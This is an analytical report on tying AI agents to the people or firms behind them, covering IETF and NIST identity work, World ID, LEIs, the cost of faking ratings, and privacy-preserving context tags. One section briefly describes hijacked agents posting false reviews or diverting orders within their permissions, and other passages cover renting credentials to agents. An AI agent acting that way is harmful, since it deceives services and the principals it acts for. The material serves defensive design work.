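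Card networks link an agent to its principal through the payment. In March 2026 Mastercard released Verifiable Intent, a protocol it had developed with Google. *The Three Levels*, an anonymous position paper, says the protocol creates a tamper-resistant record linked to identity. Loosemore sees the first such schemes as a sign that signed instructions, narrowly limited payment methods and good records can work together, but does not yet know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. For payments, the link to a principal can be strong because a bank has normally checked its customer's identity. But these links can't be used to count principals, since one customer may hold cards from several banks.

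*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an IETF draft whose fifth revision appeared on 27 October, ties agent identities to hardware. At its two highest levels of assurance, an agent must prove that it controls a particular security chip or physical security token that the manufacturer has certified. The registry stores a fingerprint of the device and never issues it a second identity, even after the owner retires the first. In the earlier formula for phone verification, $K\lceil g/m\rceil + gc$, this fixes $m$ at 1, so nobody can spread the cost of one device over several accounts. If a token costs $30, a hundred identities cost $3,000. Drake insists on a single global registry because the same token could otherwise be used to get an identity from each of several registries. At the lower levels, which accept cloud-based or purely software keys, an owner can often create more keys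 at will.

However, the registry does not record who the principal is. Drake excludes operators' contact details from the record and allows agents to enrol with no human operator. If the bakery ran one agent on each of two laptops, the agents would have two unrelated records, and a company with 500 suitable laptops could obtain 500 identities without buying anything. The scheme is more useful against evasion, because nobody can delete an agent's old identity or assign it to someone else, so an agent with a bad record needs another device to start afresh. Other services can attach claims about ownership to the identifier, but then the binding depends on whoever makes those claims.

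### Standards work in late 2026

Standards bodies have spent much of 2026 working out how to combine such pieces. When Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April, the IETF's AI Identity Management System was an individual's draft that combined existing standards and still had unwritten security sections. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that an IETF working group on the identity of running software had taken it on by December. She also describes two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, and Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth.

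The IETF's OAuth group held a series of online meetings from September to reconsider its assumptions. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that discussing a proposal there does not make it an accepted standard. In November, the OAuth group met the group on running software in San Francisco. They discussed whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). A reputation attached to the software would apply to every customer who uses it, while one attached to an instance could disappear when the task ends. Neither reputation would follow the principal unless the record also named the principal.

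Work on tracing chains of delegation is at an earlier stage. The same San Francisco meeting included a session on auditing what agents do and who authorised it, but according to the IETF agenda, the session was to discuss whether to form a working group, and presentations of draft solutions were not allowed.

In the United States, NIST published a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should last or exist for only one task, and whether it should depend on hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September (NIST, 2026), and *Design Tenets for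 Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and Galluzzo, 2026) appeared in October. A demonstration project is due to follow the concept paper, but it was still at the planning stage in November, according to the programme entry for the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). A service that wants to count principals today therefore has to choose its own issuers and its own rules for accepting chains.

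### Weaker and stronger bindings

A system that counts parties can usefully rank bindings by what it takes to appear as one more principal. The estimates below are rough.

| Binding | What somebody has checked | Cost of appearing as another principal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared | Nothing | Nothing |
| Platform account | Whatever the platform asks for, perhaps a phone number | Nothing to about 25 US cents |
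| Domain | Control of a domain name | About $10 a year |
| Verified legal person | Identity documents or a company register | The fee for founding a company, or use of someone else's identity |
| Unique human | Also that the person has no earlier credential | Use of another person's credential |

A self-declared owner's name is still useful when the owner is honest. The firm with 500 openly declared agents could list them on its website, and a review site could then count them as one reviewer. But anyone can write the bakery's name in an agent's profile, so the name doesn't prove that the agent belongs to the bakery unless the bakery confirms it.

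The order in the table is not strict. A domain that a bank has used for twenty years is better evidence of a distinct party than the papers of a company founded last week, even though the company has passed a more thorough check. Hardware does not fit the ranking, since a security token can cost more than a domain but reveal less about its owner. The credential a service should require also depends on what the service is counting. A cost of ten dollars per identity may deter someone trying to raise the rating of a €15 lamp, but not someone trying to swing a vote over a million euros.

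Checks on legal persons are the highest level of check that ordinary institutions already provide. They do not prevent one person from owning four companies, so limiting each person or organisation to one root is a separate problem.

A strong root also does little good if a later link is weak. NIST warns that secret keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a bakery employee leaves the agent's key in such a file, anyone who reads it can act under a verified company's name. Issuers can be weak links too. Drake points out that a service which accepts a registrar's credential relies on that registrar to have checked properly. A service that accepts twenty issuers equally is only as hard to fool as the most careless of them, because an attacker can choose where to apply.

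### What a valid chain leaves unproved

Even if every signature is correct, the agent may have stopped following its principal's instructions. Permission limits prevent some of the harm. A hijacked buying agent still can't spend more than €2,000 per order, but it can send flour to the intruder's address within that limit. Spending caps protect reputation systems even less. An agent with permission to review suppliers can post a false review without exceeding that permission, and the review will count as the bakery's honest opinion.

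An agent can also go wrong without an intruder. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so even a correct credential does not guarantee what the agent will do next. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes checking whether a running agent performs as its declared model should. This could expose an owner who has secretly swapped the model, but it might miss a hijacking.

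A signature does not always reflect a decision by the principal. NIST warns that people start to click "allow" out of habit when agents ask for approval too often. The resulting delegation is valid, and the principal may be held to it, but it is poor evidence of what they wanted. In Dock's demonstration, the airline has Peter log in to its website to approve the delegation, rather than letting the agent pass on his answer. This stops the agent from inventing the approval, but Peter could still approve the delegation without reading it.

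A valid signature also doesn't show that only one copy of the agent is running. It proves that some process had access to the secret key, and fifty copies with the same key can all sign. A security chip can keep the key on one device by preventing anyone from extracting it, but the chip will still sign for any program on that device that has permission to use the key.

Services can detect some copied keys with a counter. WebAuthn, a standard for logging in with security keys, lets each signature include a number that rises with every use. If the mill has already seen number 45 and then receives a new signature with number 41, it has reason to suspect that the key has been copied. Counters are better at revealing theft than copies the owner made on purpose, because an owner who runs fifty copies can have them all draw numbers from one shared counter, and the mill will see nothing unusual.

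Finally, the owner may have lent out the key. An ordinary bearer token works for whoever holds it. NIST recommends adding demonstrated proof-of-possession, which requires the sender to also sign with a key linked to the token, so a thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it. But this doesn't stop an owner from handing over both the token and the key. An owner can also keep the key in a security chip and sign whatever a paying customer sends, and every technical check will still succeed.

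Binding does make lending riskier. If the bakery lets $m$ use its identity to praise D, any complaint about the praise can be recorded against the bakery's root and affect all the bakery's agents. A company that has spent years building its record would want a high price for taking that risk. A shell company with no record has little to lose and may exist specifically to lend its identity. A service would therefore do well to give a new root less weight than an established one, even when both have passed the same check.

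### Agents with no natural issuer

A company that runs its own agents can issue their credentials itself, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, but the rest could start doing so without outside approval. Companies that share a marketplace have federated governance and can agree on which issuers to accept. An open environment has no central authority, so there may be no issuer that everyone accepts, and no one may be able to require agents to carry a credential.

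A person who downloads a model and runs an agent at home is in this last position. No employer vouches for the agent, and no hosting company knows the owner. The owner can generate keys and sign a delegation in minutes, but the signature leads back only to another key that the same person made. A bank, a phone company, a hardware maker or a government could vouch for that key, but each would leave some people out. The European Union's digital identity wallets are one candidate, but Otsuka and colleagues note that they are designed for citizens rather than agents. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, is in the early phases of exploring how to give agents credentials bound to their users' identities. NIST's own demonstration project will not solve this problem soon because, as Hogan Lovells explains, it excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

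Many agents don't identify themselves as agents. Loosemore describes software that operates the user's browser or phone, so the service receives the same cookies and device signals it would get from the user. Such an agent acts through its user's account, so it is tied to a person only as firmly as the account is. If the account required only an email address, a thousand of these agents can look like a thousand ordinary customers.

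When only some agents have credentials, a service can also infer less from the credentials it sees. A valid credential proves who owns one agent, but the same principal may be running others without credentials. Only a service that requires a credential from everyone can use roots to put an upper limit on how many identities one principal has there, and it must turn away anyone who has no issuer.

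Suppose 1,000 honest principals have one agent each on a service and only 300 of the agents hold credentials. An attacker adds 10,000 agents without credentials. If the service counts every agent equally, the attacker has 91% of the votes. If it ignores agents without credentials, the attacker has none, but 700 honest principals lose their votes as well. A compromise is to give all the agents without credentials a fixed total weight $w$, which they share equally. If there are $B$ principals with credentials, each with one vote, the attacker's share stays below

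$$\frac{w}{B+w}$$

however many agents it adds. With $B=300$ and $w=100$, the limit is 25%, and the attacker in this example gets 23%. The 700 honest principals without credentials are left with about six and a half votes between them. The attacker can no longer win by numbers alone, but can still drown out everyone who has no issuer. To give those people a real say, the service has to find out which of the remaining agents probably belong together, and it must do so without their help.

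### Knowing who asks and deciding whether to agree

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the identity layer now being built for agents will reveal who is knocking but not "whether to open the door". This is right for a single request. Before shipping flour, the mill should check whether the order falls within the agent's permission and whether the payment will clear, since even a verified company can fail to pay. Flanagan adds that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. If the buyer pays in advance, the mill may not need to know who the buyer is.

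When the review site counts the three reports in D's favour, the purpose of each report matters less than whether the three agents behind them share an owner. If all three had to present a root, a common root would show that they do, and the site would need only proof that the roots are the same.

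## Limiting each person or organisation to one root credential

A common root credential reveals that agents belong to the same party $m$ only if $m$ has just one root. If the cheapest root that the review site accepts costs $c$, then $m$ can get one for each of its $g$ agents and appear as $g$ separate principals for about $gc$. Binding therefore prevents fabrication only to the extent that a second root is expensive.

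*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes how an issuer could limit each person to one credential. The issuer checks at enrolment that the applicant has never had one. Afterwards, it either lets credentials expire or periodically checks that the same person still holds them. The proposal covers only people. Companies need other rules, because the owner of one company can quickly set up another.

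### Recognising a person who has enrolled before

An issuer can give someone a second credential by failing to recognise a returning applicant, or deny an honest newcomer a credential by mistaking them for an existing holder.

The cheapest method is to rely on a list that a government already keeps. The issuer asks for a passport or tax number and refuses any number that has already been used. Adler and colleagues point out that the issuer can record that a number has been used without recording which credential its owner received. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, so the issuer can check the signature. Where an identity card has no such chip, applicants often send a photo or video, and AI can fake both. Even genuine documents do not guarantee one credential per person, since someone with two nationalities can hold two passports. About 850 million people have no official identity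 document at all. Refugees often struggle to get one, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics.

Biometric systems need no papers. A scanner turns an iris or fingerprint into a code and compares it with the code of everyone already enrolled, which makes errors accumulate as the system grows. If two different people's codes match with probability $f$, and $N$ people have enrolled, an honest newcomer gets through with probability

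$$(1-f)^N.$$

With six million people enrolled and $f$ at one in a million, only about one honest newcomer in 400 would be accepted. The issuer would need $f$ below about one in 600 million to turn away fewer than 1% of honest newcomers. It can lower $f$ by demanding a closer match, but no two scans of the same eye are identical, so a stricter test also misses more people who come back for a second credential.

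The method's main attraction is that nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint to enrol. But Adler and colleagues warn that accuracy can differ between demographic groups, in which case some groups will be wrongly refused more often. An ordinary camera may also accept a fake eye or finger. A purpose-built scanner may resist fakes, but it requires everyone to trust that its manufacturer has not added a back door.

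In-person events, sometimes called pseudonym parties, rely on the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time. Everyone gathers at the same hour, the organisers close the doors, and each person receives one token on the way out without having to give a name. This meets Douceur's requirement to test all participants simultaneously on a resource they have in equal amounts. However, if several towns hold events, each has to trust the others not to issue tokens to invented attendees. The events also exclude people who are ill, at work or looking after children, and they have to be repeated whenever the tokens expire. Idena, a blockchain project, moved the idea online by having all its members solve puzzles in the same short session, which works only as long as software can't solve the puzzles.

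The remaining method is vouching, in which the issuer starts with some people it has verified in another way, and they vouch for people they know. Friends can usually tell that someone exists, but they can't tell whether that person's colleagues have vouched for them under another name. Someone whose workplace and football club have no members in common might therefore get two credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest adding biometrics or comparing each applicant's social ties with those of known cheats, though they concede that the comparison will produce errors. People with few contacts may not get a credential at all. Idena had several thousand members in 2022 and Proof of Humanity, which combines vouching with videos, had about 17,000, so neither has shown that its approach works for millions of people.

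Lost phones cause trouble for all of these methods. If the issuer has kept no record of which credential belongs to whom, it cannot cancel the old one when it issues a replacement, and anyone who falsely reports a loss ends up with two. Short lifetimes limit the damage, since credentials that last a month can overlap for a month at most. But a user banned from a service could still report a loss and return with a clean record.

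Adler and colleagues nevertheless prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. Their limit is therefore one credential per person *per issuer*. A review site that accepts four issuers lets each person appear as four people, which is exactly as many as $m$ needs for A, B, C and D. The site could accept only one issuer, but it would lose honest people whom that issuer cannot enrol. It could also ask the issuers to compare their lists, but this would reduce privacy somewhat.

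### World ID and its tools for agents

The largest system that Adler and colleagues list is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. World had announced six million sign-ups by July 2024. Its scanner, the Orb, takes images of a person's eyes and face, computes an iris code and checks that the person has not verified before. According to World's description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copy. The person receives a World ID, which can serve as a root credential.

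World announced a version for agents, AgentKit, on 17 March 2026, as ForkLog reported. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that a verified person can delegate their World ID to AI agents through it, and the agents can then prove to a website that a unique human is behind them. The search company Exa uses AgentKit to ration free trials. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, it counts uses per human, so all agents under the same World ID share one allowance, however many there are. An agent without a World ID can still use the service by paying.

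This live service counts by principal, although a few free trials give people little reason to attack it. World has since opened AgentKit to individuals, who can link agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. In October it launched tools for banks that include checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

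Low enrolment is a bigger problem than technology. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up. Its app has been available in more than 150 countries since October, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that users must still visit an Orb to prove they are unique humans. A service that required a World ID today would probably turn away most of its honest users.

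Adler and colleagues expect even voluntary credentials to put pressure on cheats, because once honest principals start verifying their agents, others will wonder why the remaining agents are unverified. The argument comes from economic models of disclosure, in which withholding information looks suspicious because anyone with good news would share it. But these models assume that honest parties are able to share it. Someone with no passport and no Orb within reach can't verify their agents, so a service that treats unverified agents as suspicious will penalise that person along with the cheats.

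### Why companies need different rules

Scanning a director's iris doesn't establish how many companies the director runs. The closest thing companies have to a unique number is the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis to keep track of who was trading with whom. An accredited issuer checks the applicant against a business register, and each legal entity may hold only one LEI. The foundation that oversees the system has also developed a signed version, the vLEI. A company can use its vLEI to issue credentials to the people who act for it, and the bakery could use one as its root credential.

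Each legal entity can have only one LEI, but one decision-maker can control many legal entities. A banking group with 500 subsidiaries can legitimately hold 500 LEIs, because each subsidiary signs its own contracts. LEI records name the parent company that includes a subsidiary in its accounts, so a review site could trace all 500 back to one group. This fails when the common owner is a person. If one woman directly owns four companies, none has a parent company, so the records don't link them.

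To merge those four, the site needs to identify their beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Many countries require companies to report anyone who holds more than about 25% of the shares. Four partners with exactly 25% each would go unreported under that rule, although companies must usually report people who control them in other ways too. An owner who wants to stay hidden can evade both requirements by using a nominee, someone who lends the owner their name.

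Outsiders often cannot consult company ownership records. In 2022 the European Court of Justice struck down, on privacy grounds, the EU rule that had opened ownership registers to the general public. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Britain, by contrast, has required new company directors to verify their identity since November 2025. That makes it harder to found companies under invented names, but a verified person can still found several.

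A site could combine the two approaches by tying each company to a verified human and limiting how many companies one human may represent. Anyone with more shell companies than the limit allows would then have to pay nominees to represent the rest. The limit would sometimes be unfair to people who legitimately run several businesses, and a cooperative with 10,000 members would count the same as a company with one. Whether this equal weighting matters depends on what the site is counting. For reviews of flour suppliers, each bakery that has bought flour is one customer, whatever its size. For a vote on how to spend public money, perhaps companies should not have votes.

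A company's age is some evidence that it is more than a shell. However, people who sell companies also stock "shelf companies" that they founded years ago, so a buyer can get an older company by paying more.

### Charging for identities instead

If uniqueness is so hard to check, a service could give up on it and charge for each identity. Suppose an attacker gains $G$ by appearing as $k$ parties, while an honest participant gains $h$ from taking part. A fee $f$ per identity deters the attacker and keeps the honest participant only if

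$$\frac{G}{k} < f \le h.$$

A fee must be at least $30 per identity to deter an attacker who stands to gain $600 from twenty identities. A shop owner may pay that to join a marketplace, but hardly anyone will pay it to review a €15 lamp. Adler and colleagues make the same objection to paid subscriptions, which are hardest on people with low incomes and still don't stop the most profitable abuse.

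A stake is easier on honest participants than a fee because they get it back. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a study of agent reputations on three blockchains, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that reviewers could put up a stake and lose it after a successful dispute. At 5% interest, locking up $1,000 for a month costs an honest reviewer about $4. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of losing the stake loses an average of $100 per identity. The attacker's cost is much higher relative to the honest reviewer's than it would be with a fee, but only people with $1,000 to spare can take part. Someone also has to decide the disputes, and a rival could file false ones to destroy an honest reviewer's stake.

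They also suggest weighting each review by how much the reviewer has paid. Party $m$ could respond by having A pay D $100 and D send the money back, which costs only the transaction fees. If the marketplace keeps a 5% commission, the same trick costs $5, so the weight should depend on money that the reviewer can't recover.

Computational tests charge in processor time, which is cheap and favours whoever has the most efficient hardware.

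Charging also makes it hard to give poorer participants a fair say. A service might make votes equal to the square root of the deposit, rather than proportional to it. Then $100 in one identity gives 10 votes, but splitting it across 100 identities gives 100 votes. Any rule that favours small deposits like this rewards people for pretending to be many small depositors, so the service still needs proof that they are different people.

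### The price of a better rating

Reputation scores allow a more exact calculation. Suppose D has $n$ ratings with a mean of $m$ (here a number rather than the party), and its owner wants to raise the mean to a threshold $t$ by adding $k$ ratings at the maximum, $v$. The new mean is

$$\frac{nm+kv}{n+k},$$

and setting this to at least $t$ gives

$$k=\left\lceil \frac{n(t-m)}{v-t}\right\rceil.$$

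With 20 ratings averaging 80, a threshold of 90 and a maximum of 100, the owner needs $20\times10/10=20$ top ratings. Xiong and colleagues measured a median cost of $0.0027 per rating on Base, one of the three blockchains, so twenty cost about five cents. (The registry they studied did not even enforce a maximum, so a single rating of 290 would have had the same effect.)

If the registry counts each principal once, the owner needs twenty other roots, because D's own principal doesn't count. At an assumed $30 to rent each root, the total cost rises to $600. The table applies the same prices to other attacks on a scale from 0 to 100.

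| Attack | Ratings needed | At $0.0027 per rating | At $30 per principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise 20 ratings from 80 to 90 | 20 | $0.05 | $600 |
| Raise 200 ratings from 80 to 90 | 200 | $0.54 | $6,000 |
| Raise 20 ratings from 80 to 95 | 60 | $0.16 | $1,800 |
| Lower a rival's 20 ratings from 90 to 80 | 3 | $0.01 | $90 |

Raising an established agent's mean rating takes more new ratings, and the last few points take the most. Lowering a high mean takes far fewer, because a rating of zero is much further from a mean of 90 than a rating of 100 is. Lowering the mean of $n$ ratings from $m$ to $t$ takes $n(m-t)/t$ zero ratings, rounded up. A registry that makes scores hard to inflate might still leave its best agents open to attack by three hired critics. It could reduce this difference by using the median rating, which a few extreme values barely affect.

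### Renting, stealing and coercing credentials

The assumed $30 has some basis in a real market, though the price there was for a different product, a credential bought outright. In May 2023 The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* relayed a report by the Chinese outlet BlockBeats that people in China were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. The buyers could not yet sign up themselves and presumably wanted the cryptocurrency that World planned to give its members. World admitted to "a few hundred instances" in which people had enrolled for money and the credential had gone to someone else's phone. But Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* points out that BlockBeats did not establish whether the scans were genuine or worked. The figure is also more than three years old.

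World's rewards for signing up give a rough idea of what people will accept. In 2023 it gave new members cryptocurrency worth about $50 in most places, and The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* cites people in Kenya who queued for the Orb because they needed the money. According to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025), people in São Paulo were later offered about $105, and the company said at least 400,000 residents had their irises scanned between November 2024 and February 2025. These people kept their World IDs, but many of them might also accept a few tens of dollars to lend out a credential they rarely use.

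Agents make it easier to lend a credential. The buyers of 2023 needed the credential on their own phones, but with delegation the owner can keep the phone and authorise the buyer's agent. To a website, this looks the same as a person authorising their own assistant. Adler and colleagues predict that "authentication farms" will appear wherever a service sets no limit per credential, with people verifying account after account and handing them over to AI. They compare this to the existing trade in which people solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. A shared allowance like Exa's at least limits what a buyer gets from each person.

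World's main defence against the outright sale of a World ID is that the original owner can reclaim it by visiting an Orb again. A buyer who might lose the credential the next day will offer less for it or pay only after using it. A falling black-market price can therefore mean that the defence is working, so the price per rating delivered is a more useful measure. Reclaiming does not stop an owner from renting out the credential one rating at a time.

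Adler and colleagues note that easy recovery also makes theft less rewarding, because the thief can't expect to keep the credential for long. Stealing twenty credentials from twenty phones is hard work, but an intruder who broke into a company that stores keys for thousands of people would get them all at once. A dishonest issuer could get credentials even more easily, by signing them for people who don't exist, so Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits.

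Someone could also coerce people into giving ratings instead of paying them. For example, an employer with twenty staff could tell them all to have their agents give the firm's product top marks. All twenty credentials would belong to different people, and the employer would save the $600. One vote per person favours whoever has power over many people, such as a large employer or a government, whereas fees favour the rich. Elections deal with this through the secret ballot, which prevents voters from proving how they voted and so discourages vote buying. But signed ratings on a public blockchain let a buyer or an employer check that each person did as they were told. Hiding who gave which rating would help, unless the credential's owner has handed over the key or delegated to the buyer's agent.

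An attacker can therefore obtain root credentials at a price. The $600 would deter anyone who expected to earn less than that from ten extra points, but not a seller who expected to earn $5,000. It would deter the owner of the typical agent on Base, which Xiong and colleagues found had received about 70 cents in payments. The cost per agent falls if the attacker can reuse the credentials. Twenty roots rented for $600 could promote a hundred agents for $6 each, just as one SIM card can verify several accounts. If the registry let each root rate no more than five agents during the rental, the cost would be $120 per agent. To enforce that limit, the registry has to recognise a root it has seen before, but it doesn't need to know whose it is.

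## Showing that agents share a principal without naming the principal

An ordinary delegation chain lets a registry recognise when the same root returns, because the bakery's public key is at the top of every chain it issues. But the bakery shows the same key to the mill, the bank and the recruitment site, so these services could track the bakery across all three if they pooled their records.

Most services don't need to know the principal's name. A mill that delivers to a bakery on credit may need the bakery's name in case it has to sue. But a review site only needs to know whether two agents have the same principal, and a company that gives away free trials only needs to be sure that nobody takes too many. *Naming* reveals the principal $\pi(i)$, *linking* reveals whether $\pi(i)=\pi(j)$, and *capping* guarantees $|C_p| \le N$ within one service without revealing either.

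### Computing a context tag

Austria has given its residents a different identifier for each area of government since 2004. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026), in *bPk#*, explain that a central authority encrypts a resident's registration number $u$ with its secret key $k$ and hashes the result together with the name of the service:

$$\text{identifier} = \mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{Enc}_k(u),\ \text{service}).$$

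A resident has one identifier at the tax office and another at the hospital. Neither institution can convert its identifier into the other's, because a hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The encryption is necessary because registration numbers are short. Without it, anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

The authority computes these identifiers on request, more than 2.5 billion times a year, so it learns who logs in where and how often. An earlier Austrian citizen card gave people their own encrypted number so they could compute the identifiers themselves, but they could not prove that they had done it correctly. A service could not tell a genuine identifier from a random string, so one person could have invented a new identifier for every vote.

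A context tag for agents takes the authority out of the calculation and adds the missing proof:

1. On enrolling, the principal picks a large random number $s$ and keeps it secret. The issuer signs $s$ in a sealed form, without seeing it, because anyone who knows $s$ can compute all the principal's tags.
2. For a context $c$, such as a marketplace's domain name, the principal turns $c$ into a number $h$ by a public rule and computes $t = h^s \bmod M$, which is the remainder when $h^s$ is divided by a large prime $M$.
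3. The principal makes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that the issuer has signed some $s$ and that $t$ comes from this $s$. The proof also covers the agent's public key, so that no other agent can copy it.
4. The agent presents $t$ and the proof, and signs a fresh random number from the service with its own key. The service checks the proof with the issuer's public key and compares $t$ with the tags it has already seen.

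All agents of one principal depend on the same $s$, so they show the same $t$ within a context. In another context $h$ is different, so $t$ is too, and nobody without $s$ can tell that the two tags come from the same principal.

Small numbers show how someone can prove that they know $s$ without revealing it. Let $M=23$, $h=2$ and $s=5$, so that $t=9$, the remainder of 32. The principal picks another random number, $r=4$, and sends $2^4=16$. The service replies with a random challenge, $e=3$, and the principal answers $z=r+es=19$. The service then checks that

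$$h^z = h^r\, t^e \pmod M.$$

Both sides leave a remainder of 3. With realistically large numbers, the service can't work out $r$ from $h^r$, so it learns nothing about $s$ from $z$. Someone who didn't know $s$ could pass only by guessing $e$ in advance.

A longer version of this exchange proves that the issuer signed the same $s$. The principal can't show the signature itself, because two services that saw the same signature would know that they had the same customer. The principal can also replace the live challenge with a hash of the public values and prepare the proof in advance, so $s$ never has to be on the agent's machine, where an intruder might steal it. Computing an identifier with its proof takes under 5 milliseconds on mid-range hardware from 2022 in the replacement that Krenn and colleagues propose for the Austrian system, and checking the proof takes under 10.

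A principal who could enrol again with a new $s$ would get new tags everywhere and leave any bad record behind. *SyRA* (Crites et al., 2025) addresses this by deriving a person's key from an identity they already have, so that each identity yields only one key.

The European Union's digital wallets, due by the end of December, come close to offering context tags. By law they must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each service. But Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, points out that the current design lets users hold several pseudonyms at one service and delete them at will. Two agents with different pseudonyms may therefore have the same principal.

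### Two principals in two marketplaces

Suppose the bakery has three agents and a café has two. All five trade on a flour market, where $h=2$, and three of them also trade on an equipment market, where $h=3$. The bakery's secret is 5, the café's is 8, and $M$ is still 23.

| Agent | Tag on the flour market | Tag on the equipment market |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery's buyer | 9 | 13 |
| Bakery's negotiator | 9 | 13 |
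| Bakery's reviewer | 9 | Not present |
| Café's buyer | 3 | 6 |
| Café's reviewer | 3 | Not present |

The flour market sees five identities but only two tags, so it counts two principals without knowing who they are. If the two markets compare their records, nothing about 9 and 13 suggests a common owner. (With numbers this small, anyone could find $s$ by trying every possibility.)

The separation is lost if even one agent, such as the bakery's buyer, uses the same public key on both markets. The markets can then match 9 with 13 and connect all the bakery's agents, including those that used different keys. Each agent therefore needs a separate key for each context.

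Tags also solve the problem of A, B, C and D. The review site treats reviews of D as one context and requires a tag from each reviewer and from D. All four agents show the same tag, so the site counts none of the reviews as independent. When A later reviews another agent, the new context gives A a different tag, so nobody can connect A's two reviews by their tags.

### Limiting numbers without linking

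The flour market can limit each principal to $N$ agents without knowing which agents belong together. The principal gives each agent a different number $i$ from 1 to $N$, computes a value from $s$, $c$ and $i$, and proves in zero knowledge that $i$ is in that range. The market refuses any value it has seen before. With $N=2$, the bakery's values might be 16 and 2, and the café's might be 4 and 18. A third agent from the bakery would have to reuse 16 or 2, so the market would refuse it.

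The market now has four agents with four unrelated values. They could have two, three or four principals, since $n$ agents must have at least $\lceil n/N \rceil$ principals. This bound is good enough for free trials but not for endorsements. If $N=4$, one principal could run all four agents, and A, B and C could all praise D while looking like three independent customers. Only $N=1$ prevents this, and then the value is effectively a context tag again, except that the service rejects a repeated value instead of grouping the agents that show it.

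Several proposals apply capping to agents. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) suggests it to limit how much agents use a website. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) sets out a two-stage design. On its first visit, an agent gives a zero-knowledge proof that an accepted body has approved it, together with a value tied to the site's domain name and the current time window, so it can't register twice. The site then issues a credential for individual requests that takes less computation. This credential follows *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun and Wood, 2025) and allows a fixed number of uses that nobody can link to one another. The two-stage proposal is a current IETF draft, but Porcelli notes that the drafts specifying the per-request credential expired in September.

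Capping makes it harder to punish anyone. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their design can't support lists of banned agents or audits of agents' past actions. Porcelli's proposal, in which an issuer gives each person a fixed supply of anonymous tokens, has the same problem. A site can end a visit but can't recognise the visitor the next day. The issuer could stop supplying tokens, but it never sees what people do with them.

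Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) sketches a scheme in which a visitor holds a credential with a hidden balance, which the site can raise or lower without learning the total. Bad behaviour then reduces the visitor's future access, even though nobody can connect the visits. An agent can carry its user's credentials, so that the user bears the consequences of its behaviour, or its operator can vouch for it. The scheme is an early design without a full security analysis.

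### Revealing a principal after abuse

A context tag lets the flour market ban the bakery's agents, but a defrauded customer may need the bakery's name. Conditional opening makes the name available later without showing it to the market. The bakery encrypts its name with an authority's public key and proves in zero knowledge that this is the name in the credential containing $s$. The market stores the encrypted name and, after a fraud, sends it with the evidence to the authority, which decrypts the name if it accepts the case.

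Everyone has to trust the authority not to decrypt names without good reason, because it could decrypt them all. A threshold scheme reduces this risk by dividing the key among several parties, so that, for example, three out of five have to cooperate to decrypt a name. The scheme then depends on who appoints the five, and on whether three of them are available when a genuine victim needs a name decrypted.

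*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in China that instead divides the information linking agents to their owners between two agencies. Its authors build and operate the system, and they wrote the paper before a launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and gives the State Information Center a reference number without the name. The Center records which agents belong to that number. To identify an agent's owner, an investigator must compel the Center to hand over the number and then compel the ministry to say whose it is.

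An attacker who breached only one agency would get only half the information needed for a trace. But both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues concede that nothing technical stops it from compelling both to hand over their halves. Nobody has to notify the person being traced, and no overseer can currently combine the agencies' logs to check a whole trace. He and colleagues also concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better.

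This system can name an agent's principal, but it doesn't let services see which agents share one. An agent proves that it has a verified principal without revealing the identifier it shares with that principal's other agents. A review site would still count A, B and C as three parties unless an investigation revealed their owner. A marketplace that banned D could not stop D's owner from returning with a new agent. The State Information Center can see all of a principal's agents and block them together, but under the rules it does so only when a government agency formally requests it. The system may also name the wrong principal. He and colleagues expect people to sell their verified identities, and because the system verifies each person only once, one paid stand-in could register any number of agents.

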